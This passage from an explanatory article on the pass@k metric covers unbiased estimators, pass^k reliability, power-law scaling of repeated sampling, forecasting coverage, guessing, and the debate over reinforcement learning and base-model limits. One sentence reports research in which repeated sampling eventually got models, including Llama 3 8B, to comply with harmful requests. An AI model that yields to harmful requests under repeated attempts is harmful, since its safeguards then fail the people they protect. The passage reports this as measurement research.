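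The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ requires independent samples that all have the same chance of success. Ordinary repeated sampling from a fixed prompt meets this condition, but more elaborate methods may not. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) describes PlanSearch, in which a model writes observations about a programming problem, combines them into plans and turns the plans into 300 to 400 programs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PlanSearch reached a pass@200 of 77.0% on a set of contest problems, compared with 55.6% for ordinary repeated sampling. Programs based on the same observation can share its mistakes, so they are not independent. The estimator still gives the chance that 200 programs picked at random from one run include a correct one, so the two methods can be compared, but the 77.0% can't be interpreted as the success rate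 of 200 independent attempts.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, can also break independence by changing the systems they work on. If one attempt refunds an order, the order is already refunded when the next attempt starts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims, and restored the original database before every attempt.

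The prompt and sampling settings must also stay the same. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. Neither of these two scores can be calculated from success rates measured at the other temperature.

The estimate also depends on the checker being correct. If unit tests accept some faulty programs, $c$ includes them, and pass@k becomes the chance of getting a program that passes the tests, even if it is faulty.

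### Counting tests as attempts

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse of pass@k in which an evaluator sets $N$ to the number of unit tests for one program and $c$ to the number it passes. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, even though both programs are wrong. Each program is a single failed attempt, so the correct inputs are $N = 1$ and $c = 0$. These give an estimated pass@1 of 0, and one attempt is too few to estimate pass@5.

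Unit tests run on one program are checks on a single draw from the model, and passing one of them doesn't solve the problem. In a simulation with three artificial agents, the misused formula gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while correct use gave 0 to 0.125. The team presents the error as current practice but demonstrates it only in its own benchmark software, so its evidence doesn't show how common the error is. (The team calls the corrected score "reliability@k", but it is ordinary pass@k.)

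In a small trial with real software, the share of tests passed was a poor substitute for full success. A coding agent made one attempt at each of five repair tasks. Its changes passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it completed only one task. In one failed attempt, the program passed all 644 tests of behaviour that already worked but failed both tests of the behaviour the agent was supposed to add.

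### When every attempt must succeed

A programmer who can discard failed attempts needs only one success. A customer-service agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. For such uses, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. For one task it equals $p^k$, and the unbiased estimate is the share of selections that contain only successes:

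$$\widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Pass@k rises with $k$ and pass^k falls. A task with a success rate of 0.9 has a pass@8 of almost exactly 1 and a pass^8 of 0.43. The plug-in formula, which underestimates pass@k, overestimates pass^k. With six successes in eight attempts and $k=4$, it gives $0.75^4 \approx 0.316$, while the unbiased estimate is 0.214.

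Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on simulated retail requests, where it succeeded on about 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the model must have succeeded very reliably on some tasks and rarely on others.

The gap remains wide in newer models. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time.

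Pass@k and pass^k can rank two models differently. In *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), and an Opus model completed 17. But Opus completed six tasks all eight times (pass^8), while Gemini completed none all eight times. With only 25 tasks, the difference of two in pass@8 could easily be due to chance.

### The best score on graded tasks

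Some tasks have degrees of success, such as writing a program that runs as fast as possible. Walder and Karkhanis extend pass@k to these tasks by taking the expected value of the highest score among $k$ samples. To estimate it, they sort the $N$ scores from lowest to highest as $g_1 \le \dots \le g_N$ and average the maximum over all selections:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{N}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,g_i$$

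The weight $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ counts the selections in which $g_i$ is the highest score, since the other $k-1$ samples must come from the $i-1$ below it. For scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and $k=2$, the estimate is 0.733. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula gives ordinary pass@k.

Another approach is to set a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, counts a task as passed under pass@k if the best of $k$ scores reaches 0.75, and under pass^k if the worst does. The result depends on the mark, so the four scores above give an estimated pass@2 of 0.5 at a mark of 0.75 and 0.833 at a mark of 0.6.

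### Pass@k and the accuracy of best-of-n

Since best-of-n needs both a right answer among its candidates and a scorer that picks it out, its accuracy on a problem is

$$\text{pass@}n \times P(\text{a right answer scores highest} \mid \text{at least one is right})$$

For a problem that the model can solve at all, this equals pass@n only if the second factor is 1, so the scorer must put a right answer first whenever there is one. A perfect checker does this by giving right answers a score of 1 and wrong ones 0. A scorer that assigns random numbers is no better than drawing once. On problem A with eight candidates, its accuracy is 0.3, although pass@8 is 0.942. A scorer that picks a right answer in 80% of the groups that contain one would reach 0.754.

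Wang and colleagues tested a partial check between these extremes. Contest problems come with a few public test cases, and they discarded every program that failed them before counting attempts against the full set of tests. PlanSearch then solved 77.1% of the problems within 20 submissions, about as many as it had solved with 200 unfiltered programs. The $k$ in this pass@20 is the number of submissions, and the model still had to generate hundreds of programs to supply them.

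## How pass@k grows with more attempts

### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than a single problem

The *miss rate*, $1-\text{pass@}k$, is the share of problems that $k$ attempts leave unsolved on average. For a single problem, it is the chance that all $k$ attempts fail, $(1-p)^k$. It falls exponentially, because each extra attempt multiplies it by $1-p$. Halving it takes about 2 more attempts on problem A, where $p$ is 0.3, and about 34 more on problem B, where $p$ is 0.02, however many attempts came before.

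A benchmark consisting of A and B has an average $p$ of 0.16, but its miss rate falls much more slowly than that of a single problem with $p = 0.16$. The table shows the miss rates in per cent.

| Attempts | Problem A | Problem B | Average of A and B | One problem with p = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 98 | 84 | 84 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 85.1 | 45.4 | 24.8 |
| 32 | under 0.01 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 0.4 |
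| 128 | under 0.01 | 7.5 | 3.8 | under 0.01 |

After 32 attempts, problem A almost certainly has at least one right answer, and nearly all the remaining failures come from B. Halving the benchmark's miss rate then takes another 34 attempts, compared with four for a problem with $p = 0.16$.

The same thing happens on any benchmark with problems of unequal difficulty. Bay and Yearick prove it with Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Since $(1-p)^k$ is convex in $p$,

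$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-p_i)^k \;\ge\; \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\Bigr)^k$$

and therefore pass@k is at most $1-(1-\text{pass@1})^k$. For two or more attempts, the two sides are equal only if every problem has the same $p$. With two attempts, the gap is exactly the variance of $p$ across the problems, which is 0.0196 for A and B.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

In their 2024 study, Brown and colleagues measured how coverage grows with independent samples on five tasks.

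| Task | Problems | Attempts per problem | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 128 | 10,000 | Answer key |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 128 | 10,000 | Answer key |
| MiniF2F-MATH (formal proofs) | 130 | 10,000 | Lean proof checker |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 140 | 10,000 | Test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite (repairs to real software) | 300 | 250 | Unit tests |

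Coverage rose with more attempts on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a full session of browsing and editing code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage was 82.9% with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. On the two tasks with answer keys, the methods tested for choosing a correct answer stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

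Some of the weakest models had the largest relative gains. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and the smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts. The team suspects that the models' training data contained too little code.

Gemma's successes were very unevenly distributed. About 280 of its 1.4 million programs (0.02%) were correct, and they were all for ten of the 140 problems (7.1%). If $p$ had been 0.0002 for every problem, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved about 86% of them.

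### The fitted curve

Over much of the range, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points to coverage. That can't continue once coverage gets close to 100%, so Brown and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp(a\,k^{b})$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are negative, so the curve rises from $e^a$ at one attempt towards 1 as $k$ grows. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025), a thesis that extends the study, reports $a=-1.33$ and $b=-0.43$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. These values give coverage of 83.2% for 100 attempts and 97.5% for 10,000, close to the measured figures.

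The curve fits less well for the same model on the formal proofs of MiniF2F-MATH, where its average error is 3.0 percentage points. For the seven other combinations of model and task that the thesis plots alongside it, the average error is between 0.2 and 2.2 points.

Taking logarithms gives $-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx |a|\,k^{-|b|}$, a power law, meaning that one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another. When coverage is high, $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ is close to the miss rate. The two values are 0.105 and 0.1 at 90% coverage, but 2.3 and 0.9 at 10% coverage.

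Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family have similar S-shaped curves, shifted sideways when $k$ is on a logarithmic scale. A weaker model would then need a constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach the same coverage. But a pure shift would leave $b$ unchanged, and in the fits of Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, $|b|$ on MATH rises from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also reports a steeper power law for models trained with more compute, on the programming problems in HumanEval. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that a single formula in model scale and the logarithm of $k$ describes pass@k well.

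### Where the power law comes from

The average miss rate falls as a power law, even though the miss rate of each individual problem falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall for the Pythia models on each of the 128 MATH problems. They attribute the slower fall of the average to the number of problems with a very small chance $p$ of success per attempt.

After $k$ attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the problems whose $p$ is far above $1/k$ and has probably not solved those whose $p$ is far below it. The miss rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with $p$ below $1/k$. Suppose the density of problems near $p=0$ is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$ for some positive $\alpha$. The share below $1/k$ is then proportional to

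$$\int_0^{1/k} p^{\alpha-1}\,dp = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

so the miss rate falls as $k^{-\alpha}$. As $k$ grows, the model finishes off one group of problems after another, but there are always harder ones left. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a density of this form near zero produces a power law with exponent $\alpha$ at large $k$. Under mild conditions they also prove the converse, that a power law implies such a density.

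The miss rate can be calculated exactly if $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with the density

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad B(\alpha,\beta)=\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}\,dp=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Averaging $(1-p)^k$ over this distribution only adds $k$ to the exponent of $1-p$, and the result is another Beta integral:

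$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)}$$

For large $k$, the last fraction approaches $k^{-\alpha}$, so

$$1-\text{pass@}k \;\approx\; \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha=\beta=1$, every value of $p$ is equally likely and the miss rate is exactly $1/(k+1)$. Nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every problem instead had the average success rate of 0.5, nine attempts would leave 0.2% unsolved.

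### What it costs to halve the miss rate

Under the power law, halving the miss rate takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts. The factor is 2 for $\alpha=1$, 4 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 16 for $\alpha=0.25$.

A Beta distribution with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=2.625$ has an average $p$ of 0.16, the same as problems A and B. The miss rate is 15.3% after 100 attempts, 7.7% after 400 and 3.9% after 1,600. The first halving takes 300 extra attempts and the second takes 1,200.

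The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the Pythia models imply that reducing the miss rate takes even more attempts. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the fitted curve gives a miss rate of about 13% on MATH after 10,000 attempts. The curve's exponent is 0.37, so halving the miss rate takes about 6.5 times as many attempts, or 65,000 per problem. The same calculation doesn't work for the smallest model, because its coverage is still so low at 10,000 attempts that $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ is far from the miss rate.

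For a Beta distribution, Bay and Yearick's formulas can be rearranged to give $\alpha = s(1-\rho)/\rho$, where $s$ is the average success rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts that comes from differences in difficulty. Progress at large $k$ is therefore slow when $s$ is low or difficulty varies widely. If $s$ and $\rho$ are both 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and each halving of the failure rate takes four times as many attempts.

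Not every set of problems produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied repeated attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests. For most models, the success rate followed a power law, but Llama 3 8B complied with every request within 10,000 attempts. No group of requests had an extremely low success rate per attempt, so its average miss rate fell faster than any power law. Even where a power law fits, it can hold only over a limited range of $k$, because a benchmark has finitely many problems. Once $k$ is far above $1/p$ for the hardest problem that the model can solve, the remaining misses on solvable problems fall exponentially.

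Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why power laws are nevertheless common: benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to results with an interesting pattern. If the first reason is right, the exponent depends on the choice of problems as well as on the model, and a curve measured on one benchmark may not apply to another.

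### Forecasting large k from a few samples

Drawing 10,000 samples for every problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers want to forecast pass@10,000 from far fewer. Walder and Karkhanis proved that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when $k$ is larger than the number of samples per problem, so a forecast has to assume something about the problems.

Testing more problems doesn't remove the need for an assumption about how success rates vary between them. Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt at each of a million problems and 16% succeed. If all the problems are equally hard, pass@8 is 75.2%. If the model always solves 16% of them and never solves the rest, pass@8 is 16%. The one-attempt results are the same in both cases. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows more generally that with $n$ attempts per problem, the counts of successes determine only the averages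 of $p, p^2, \dots, p^n$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on a problem, no matter how many problems there are. The paper recommends reading any forecast alongside the full range of values that fit the same counts.

The most obvious method is to estimate $p$ for each problem separately and put the estimates into the formula for pass@k. Brown points out that this treats every problem not yet solved as impossible. Brown also sorted the problems into a few groups, each with its own $p$. The fit to the complete coverage curves improved as the number of groups increased, up to five. But when Brown fitted this method only to values of $k$ up to 100, its forecasts of pass@10,000 were off by 22.6% on average.

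The curve $\exp(ak^b)$ did much better in the same test. Its average error was 2.5% excluding MiniF2F-MATH, but on that task its forecast for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was off by 19 percentage points. When fitted to the full data for that model and task, the curve was off by only 3 points on average, so a tolerable fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Brown used 1,000 samples per problem to get stable values up to $k=100$, which is still a large number of samples.

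Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, worked with much less data, in one comparison a total of 10,000 samples for a whole benchmark, or roughly 80 per problem. They assume that $p$ follows a Beta distribution. The probability of $c$ successes in $N$ attempts at a randomly chosen problem is then

$$\binom{N}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\;N-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

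With the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most probable, the forecast for pass@k is $1-B(\alpha,\beta+k)/B(\alpha,\beta)$. A problem with no successes in $N$ attempts doesn't have to count as impossible, because the formula allows for the chance that a solvable problem fails every time.

The team also spends more of the budget on hard problems. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they show that the ideal number of samples for a problem is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}}$, which is highest at $p = 1/(2k)$. For a pass@1,000 forecast, samples are therefore most useful on problems that the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts. More samples on a problem with $p=0.3$ add almost nothing to the forecast, since a thousand attempts will solve it anyway.

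On mathematics, programming and harmful-request data, these forecasts came closest to the results from all 10,000 samples per problem. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the estimated success rates into bins before fitting a Beta distribution, consistently underestimated pass@k at large $k$. In a simulation with 64 problems, a total of 256 samples and $k=1{,}000$, the typical error was about 0.2 percentage points for the new method and about 17 for the binned method with samples spread evenly. But the simulation favoured the new method because it drew $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution.

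Regression did worst and often predicted pass rates above 100%. But the regression that Kazdan and colleagues describe makes pass@k itself proportional to a power of $k$, which has no upper limit. Brown's curve, $\exp(ak^b)$ with a negative $a$, can never exceed 1, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with so few samples. Kazdan and colleagues expect that power-law fits may work better with larger budgets.

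Both sets of tests use samples from studies published in 2024, so they don't show how well the forecasts work for reasoning models from 2026. Those models may have a different share of problems with a very small $p$, and that share determines pass@k at large $k$. Kazdan and colleagues add that AI companies need forecasts at $k$ several orders of magnitude above 10,000.

### Problems with no chance of success

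If a model has no chance of solving a share $\pi_0$ of the problems, pass@k cannot exceed $1-\pi_0$. A Beta distribution assigns zero probability to a success rate $p$ of exactly 0, so a pass@k forecast based on it always approaches 100% as $k$ grows.

Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half the problems had a $p$ of 0.3 and the other half were impossible. The true pass@k levels off at 50%. When they spread the samples evenly, the forecasts were too high and improved only slowly with a larger budget, because a few failed attempts can't distinguish an impossible problem from a hard one. Concentrating the samples on the unsolved problems brought the forecasts to the right value much faster. The team also tested a version of the model with a separate share of problems at $p=0$. If the remaining problems follow a Beta distribution, the forecast becomes

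$$\text{pass@}k = (1-\pi_0)\left(1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\right)$$

A model that samples from all tokens gives every text some probability, so $p$ should never be exactly 0, but the sampling settings can rule out every correct answer. For CodeContests, Brown and colleagues used a top-p threshold of 0.95, which removes unlikely tokens, and a limit of 1,024 tokens per program. A faulty answer key can also make a problem practically impossible. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was marked correct at least once in 10,000 attempts on all but one of the 128 GSM8K problems, and the answer key for that one was wrong.

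Even 10,000 failures don't prove that a problem is impossible. If $p$ were 0.0003, there would be about a 5% chance that all 10,000 attempts fail, but at least one of 100,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

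## What a high pass@k says about reasoning ability

### Right answers by guessing

A high pass@k can come from lucky guesses as well as from reasoning. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that ignores the question and picks one of these numbers at random has a pass@1 of 0.1%, but its pass@1000 is $1-0.999^{1000} \approx 0.632$. With 1,000 guesses per problem, it would find the right answer to about 19 of 30 problems on average, without doing any mathematics. People often read pass@k as the share of problems that a model can solve, which assumes that right answers come from sound reasoning and that a rare success counts as an ability.

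Guessing can work even better on other benchmarks, because some answers are much more common than others. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated sampling with a baseline that submits the k most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set, regardless of the question. It used the 128 MATH problems and the samples that Brown and colleagues had released. With 1,000 attempts, the baseline had the right answer to 73% of the problems. All eight Pythia models did worse than the baseline, including the one that reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts.

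Llama-3-70B-Instruct did much better, reaching 97% after 1,000 samples, but ten of its samples followed by 990 common answers reached 91%. Yona and colleagues suspect that models either have learned an answer or can do little better than an informed guess. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, because its guesses are all different, while a model's samples often repeat.

The team also read ten Pythia-12B solutions with correct answers and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. One problem asks how far a cyclist named Mike has ridden when he meets a friend. The model reached the equation $10 = 4x$ and concluded that $x = 5$, which happens to be the right number of miles.

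### Reading the reasoning behind right answers

Stronger models seem to reach correct answers through sound reasoning more often. Brown and colleagues hand-graded 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the expected answer to a grade-school math problem, and found the reasoning sound in 96 of them (91%).

This check is weaker evidence about pass@k at large k, which depends on problems that the model rarely gets right. Suppose each sample solves a problem by sound reasoning with probability $s$ and by a lucky guess with probability $g$. Luck then accounts for a share $g/(s+g)$ of the right answers. If $g$ is 0.001, that share is 0.3% on a problem with $s = 0.3$, but two thirds on one with $s = 0.0005$. Only 15 of the 105 graded solutions came from problems with a success rate of 10% or less. Eleven of these were sound, one was not, and three belonged to a problem with a wrong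 answer key. That is encouraging, but even success rates of a few per cent are far higher than those that matter at $k = 10{,}000$.

### Why programs and proofs are harder to guess

An answer key checks a single number, while a program has to produce the right output on every test. If each correct output were a number from 0 to 999 and the program's outputs were independent random guesses, it would have a one in a thousand chance of passing one test and a one in a billion chance of passing three. Tests with yes-or-no outputs are easier to pass by guessing, but random guesses would still pass 20 of them only about once in a million attempts. In a formal proof, the reasoning is the answer, and the proof checker verifies every step, so even a proof that a model finds by luck is valid.

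This may be why the Pythia models produced many right answers on MATH but none on CodeContests, although a lack of code in their training data could also explain it. High coverage on programming problems is therefore better evidence of ability than high coverage on problems with short numerical answers, if the tests are thorough enough to reject faulty programs.

### Setting a minimum success rate with Cover@τ

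Even with sound reasoning, a model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts can hardly be relied on to solve it. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, propose a measure that makes the required success rate explicit. Cover@τ is the share of problems for which $p$ is at least τ:

$$G(\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{p_i\ge\tau\}$$

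The term in the sum is 1 if problem $i$ meets the threshold and 0 otherwise. If a benchmark has two problems, with success rates of 0.3 and 0.02, Cover@0.01 is 100%, Cover@0.2 is 50% and Cover@0.5 is 0%.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The derivative of $1-(1-\tau)^k$ is $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$, so for a single problem

$$1-(1-p)^k=\int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau$$

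The integral runs over exactly the thresholds that the problem meets. Averaging over the benchmark gives

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The weights $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ integrate to 1 for every $k$. At $k=1$ they are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As $k$ grows, more of the weight falls on small thresholds. Half of it lies below τ = 0.083 for pass@8, below 0.0054 for pass@128 and below 0.0007 for pass@1024. Pass@1024 is therefore almost the same whether a model solves a problem 5% or 95% of the time.

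Dragoi and colleagues illustrate this with a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among the 30 values would reach 97% with just 100. On a version of the test that differed more from the training problems, the model beat all of its further-trained versions at large k, but its Cover@τ curve had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025.

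The table shows percentages averaged over five tasks of this kind. KL-Cov is a variant of GRPO meant to keep a model exploring different answers.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| After GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| After KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

The right threshold depends on the use. A mathematician with a proof checker can benefit from a success rate of 0.001, while someone who asks once and can't check the answer needs a rate close to 1.

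### Base models against their trained versions

These questions matter most in a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method used to train DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems.

The study compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both versions got the same prompts and sampling settings, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained versions were ahead at $k=1$, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter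 base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at $k=128$.

The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others from the same set and on MATH500. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
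| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve, and that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can do. Their claim that base models *consistently* do better at large $k$ is too strong, because in their comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model on MATH500 at $k=256$.

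Two further tests support the sharpening view. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In the second test, which covered only two problems, the base model assigned the trained model's answers as high a probability as the more typical of its own. Distillation, in which a model learns from text written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested.

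The guessing objection applies to the AIME result, since 1,024 random guesses per problem would find about 19 of the 30 answers. To address this, the team removed 12 problems that a model could occasionally get right without reasoning, and the pass@k curves on the other 18 looked similar. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest of these problems and found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge. But judging solutions is difficult. One that they print as correct adds four numbers to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel and the final answer is right.

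Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the programming results. In one run of 51 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including only one that the base model had missed. A small replication in *What Broke & Why* (2026) also found a crossover. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8 points, but the base model was ahead at $k=64$.

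### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a correct answer doesn't necessarily indicate correct reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (for "chain of thought"), counts a sample as a success only if its reasoning and final answer are both correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and a version of that model trained with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each chain several times.

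Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model as usual, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 contest is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended. Training made little difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, another contest set, and none on Minerva. The team suggests that MATH-500 and AMC23 were too easy for the base model or already in its training data, and that Minerva's physics problems were too unlike the training problems.

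The result depends on the judge. A judge that sometimes accepts unsound reasoning favors the base model, which makes more lucky guesses, so this kind of error can't explain the gap. But a base model's answers are often untidy, so a judge that rejects sound but untidy reasoning could explain the gap by making the trained model look better than it is. Wen and colleagues checked the judge by hand on some of the hardest problems and found it reliable.

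### Whether training can add what the base model never does

One reason to expect the base model to set the limit is that GRPO compares the answers in a group with each other, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every answer fails. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way around this in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old Flash game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen the solutions. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each.

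Training failed when the team rewarded only complete solutions from the start, so they first rewarded the share of unit tests that a program passed. This improved the model enough for it to solve a puzzle occasionally. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

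This is strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only improve existing skills, and it suggests that many experiments stop too early. It doesn't prove that the base model could never succeed, because the 12,800 failures rule out an average success rate above roughly 1 in 4,300 but not a much smaller one. The partial rewards also gave the model information that ordinary pass-or-fail training doesn't provide. In separate experiments by the same team, models trained to write programs that simulate bouncing balls got better at harder versions of the training problems and at new combinations of them, but improved much less on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

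*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much success a model must encounter to learn a move. The team trained small language models from scratch on simulated games in which a key usually opens a chest. After two failures with the key, it is often better to switch to a hammer, and the team controlled how often the training games showed this switch. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232 such decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it, and training made it even rarer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it.

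The best predictor of whether a model learned the move was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. With about 35 such groups, the chance of learning it was 50%, and with about 80 it was 90%. The chance that a group of $N$ attempts contains a success is pass@N, so the base model's pass@N determines how much training a rare skill needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p=0.001$ and groups have 16 attempts, pass@16 is 1.6%, and getting 35 successful groups would take about 2,200 groups in total. The figure of 35 depends on the training recipe and comes from models with at most 85 million parameters, so it may be quite different for large models. But the experiment makes it doubtful that sharpening is inherent to reinforcement learning, because a skill can look out of reach simply when the training budget is too small.

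The effect of reinforcement learning on pass@k may also depend on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the models had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@32.

Some trained models do not fall behind their base models at any $k$ tested. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which released several of the models that Yue and colleagues used, reported a trained model that stayed 13 to 30 points above its base up to $k=128$. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO raised a small Qwen3 model's pass@1 from 19.2% to 42.6% and its pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%. The trained model's lead shrank from 23 points at $k=1$ to 7 at $k=32$, and the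 curves might cross at a larger $k$.

### New successes hidden in the average

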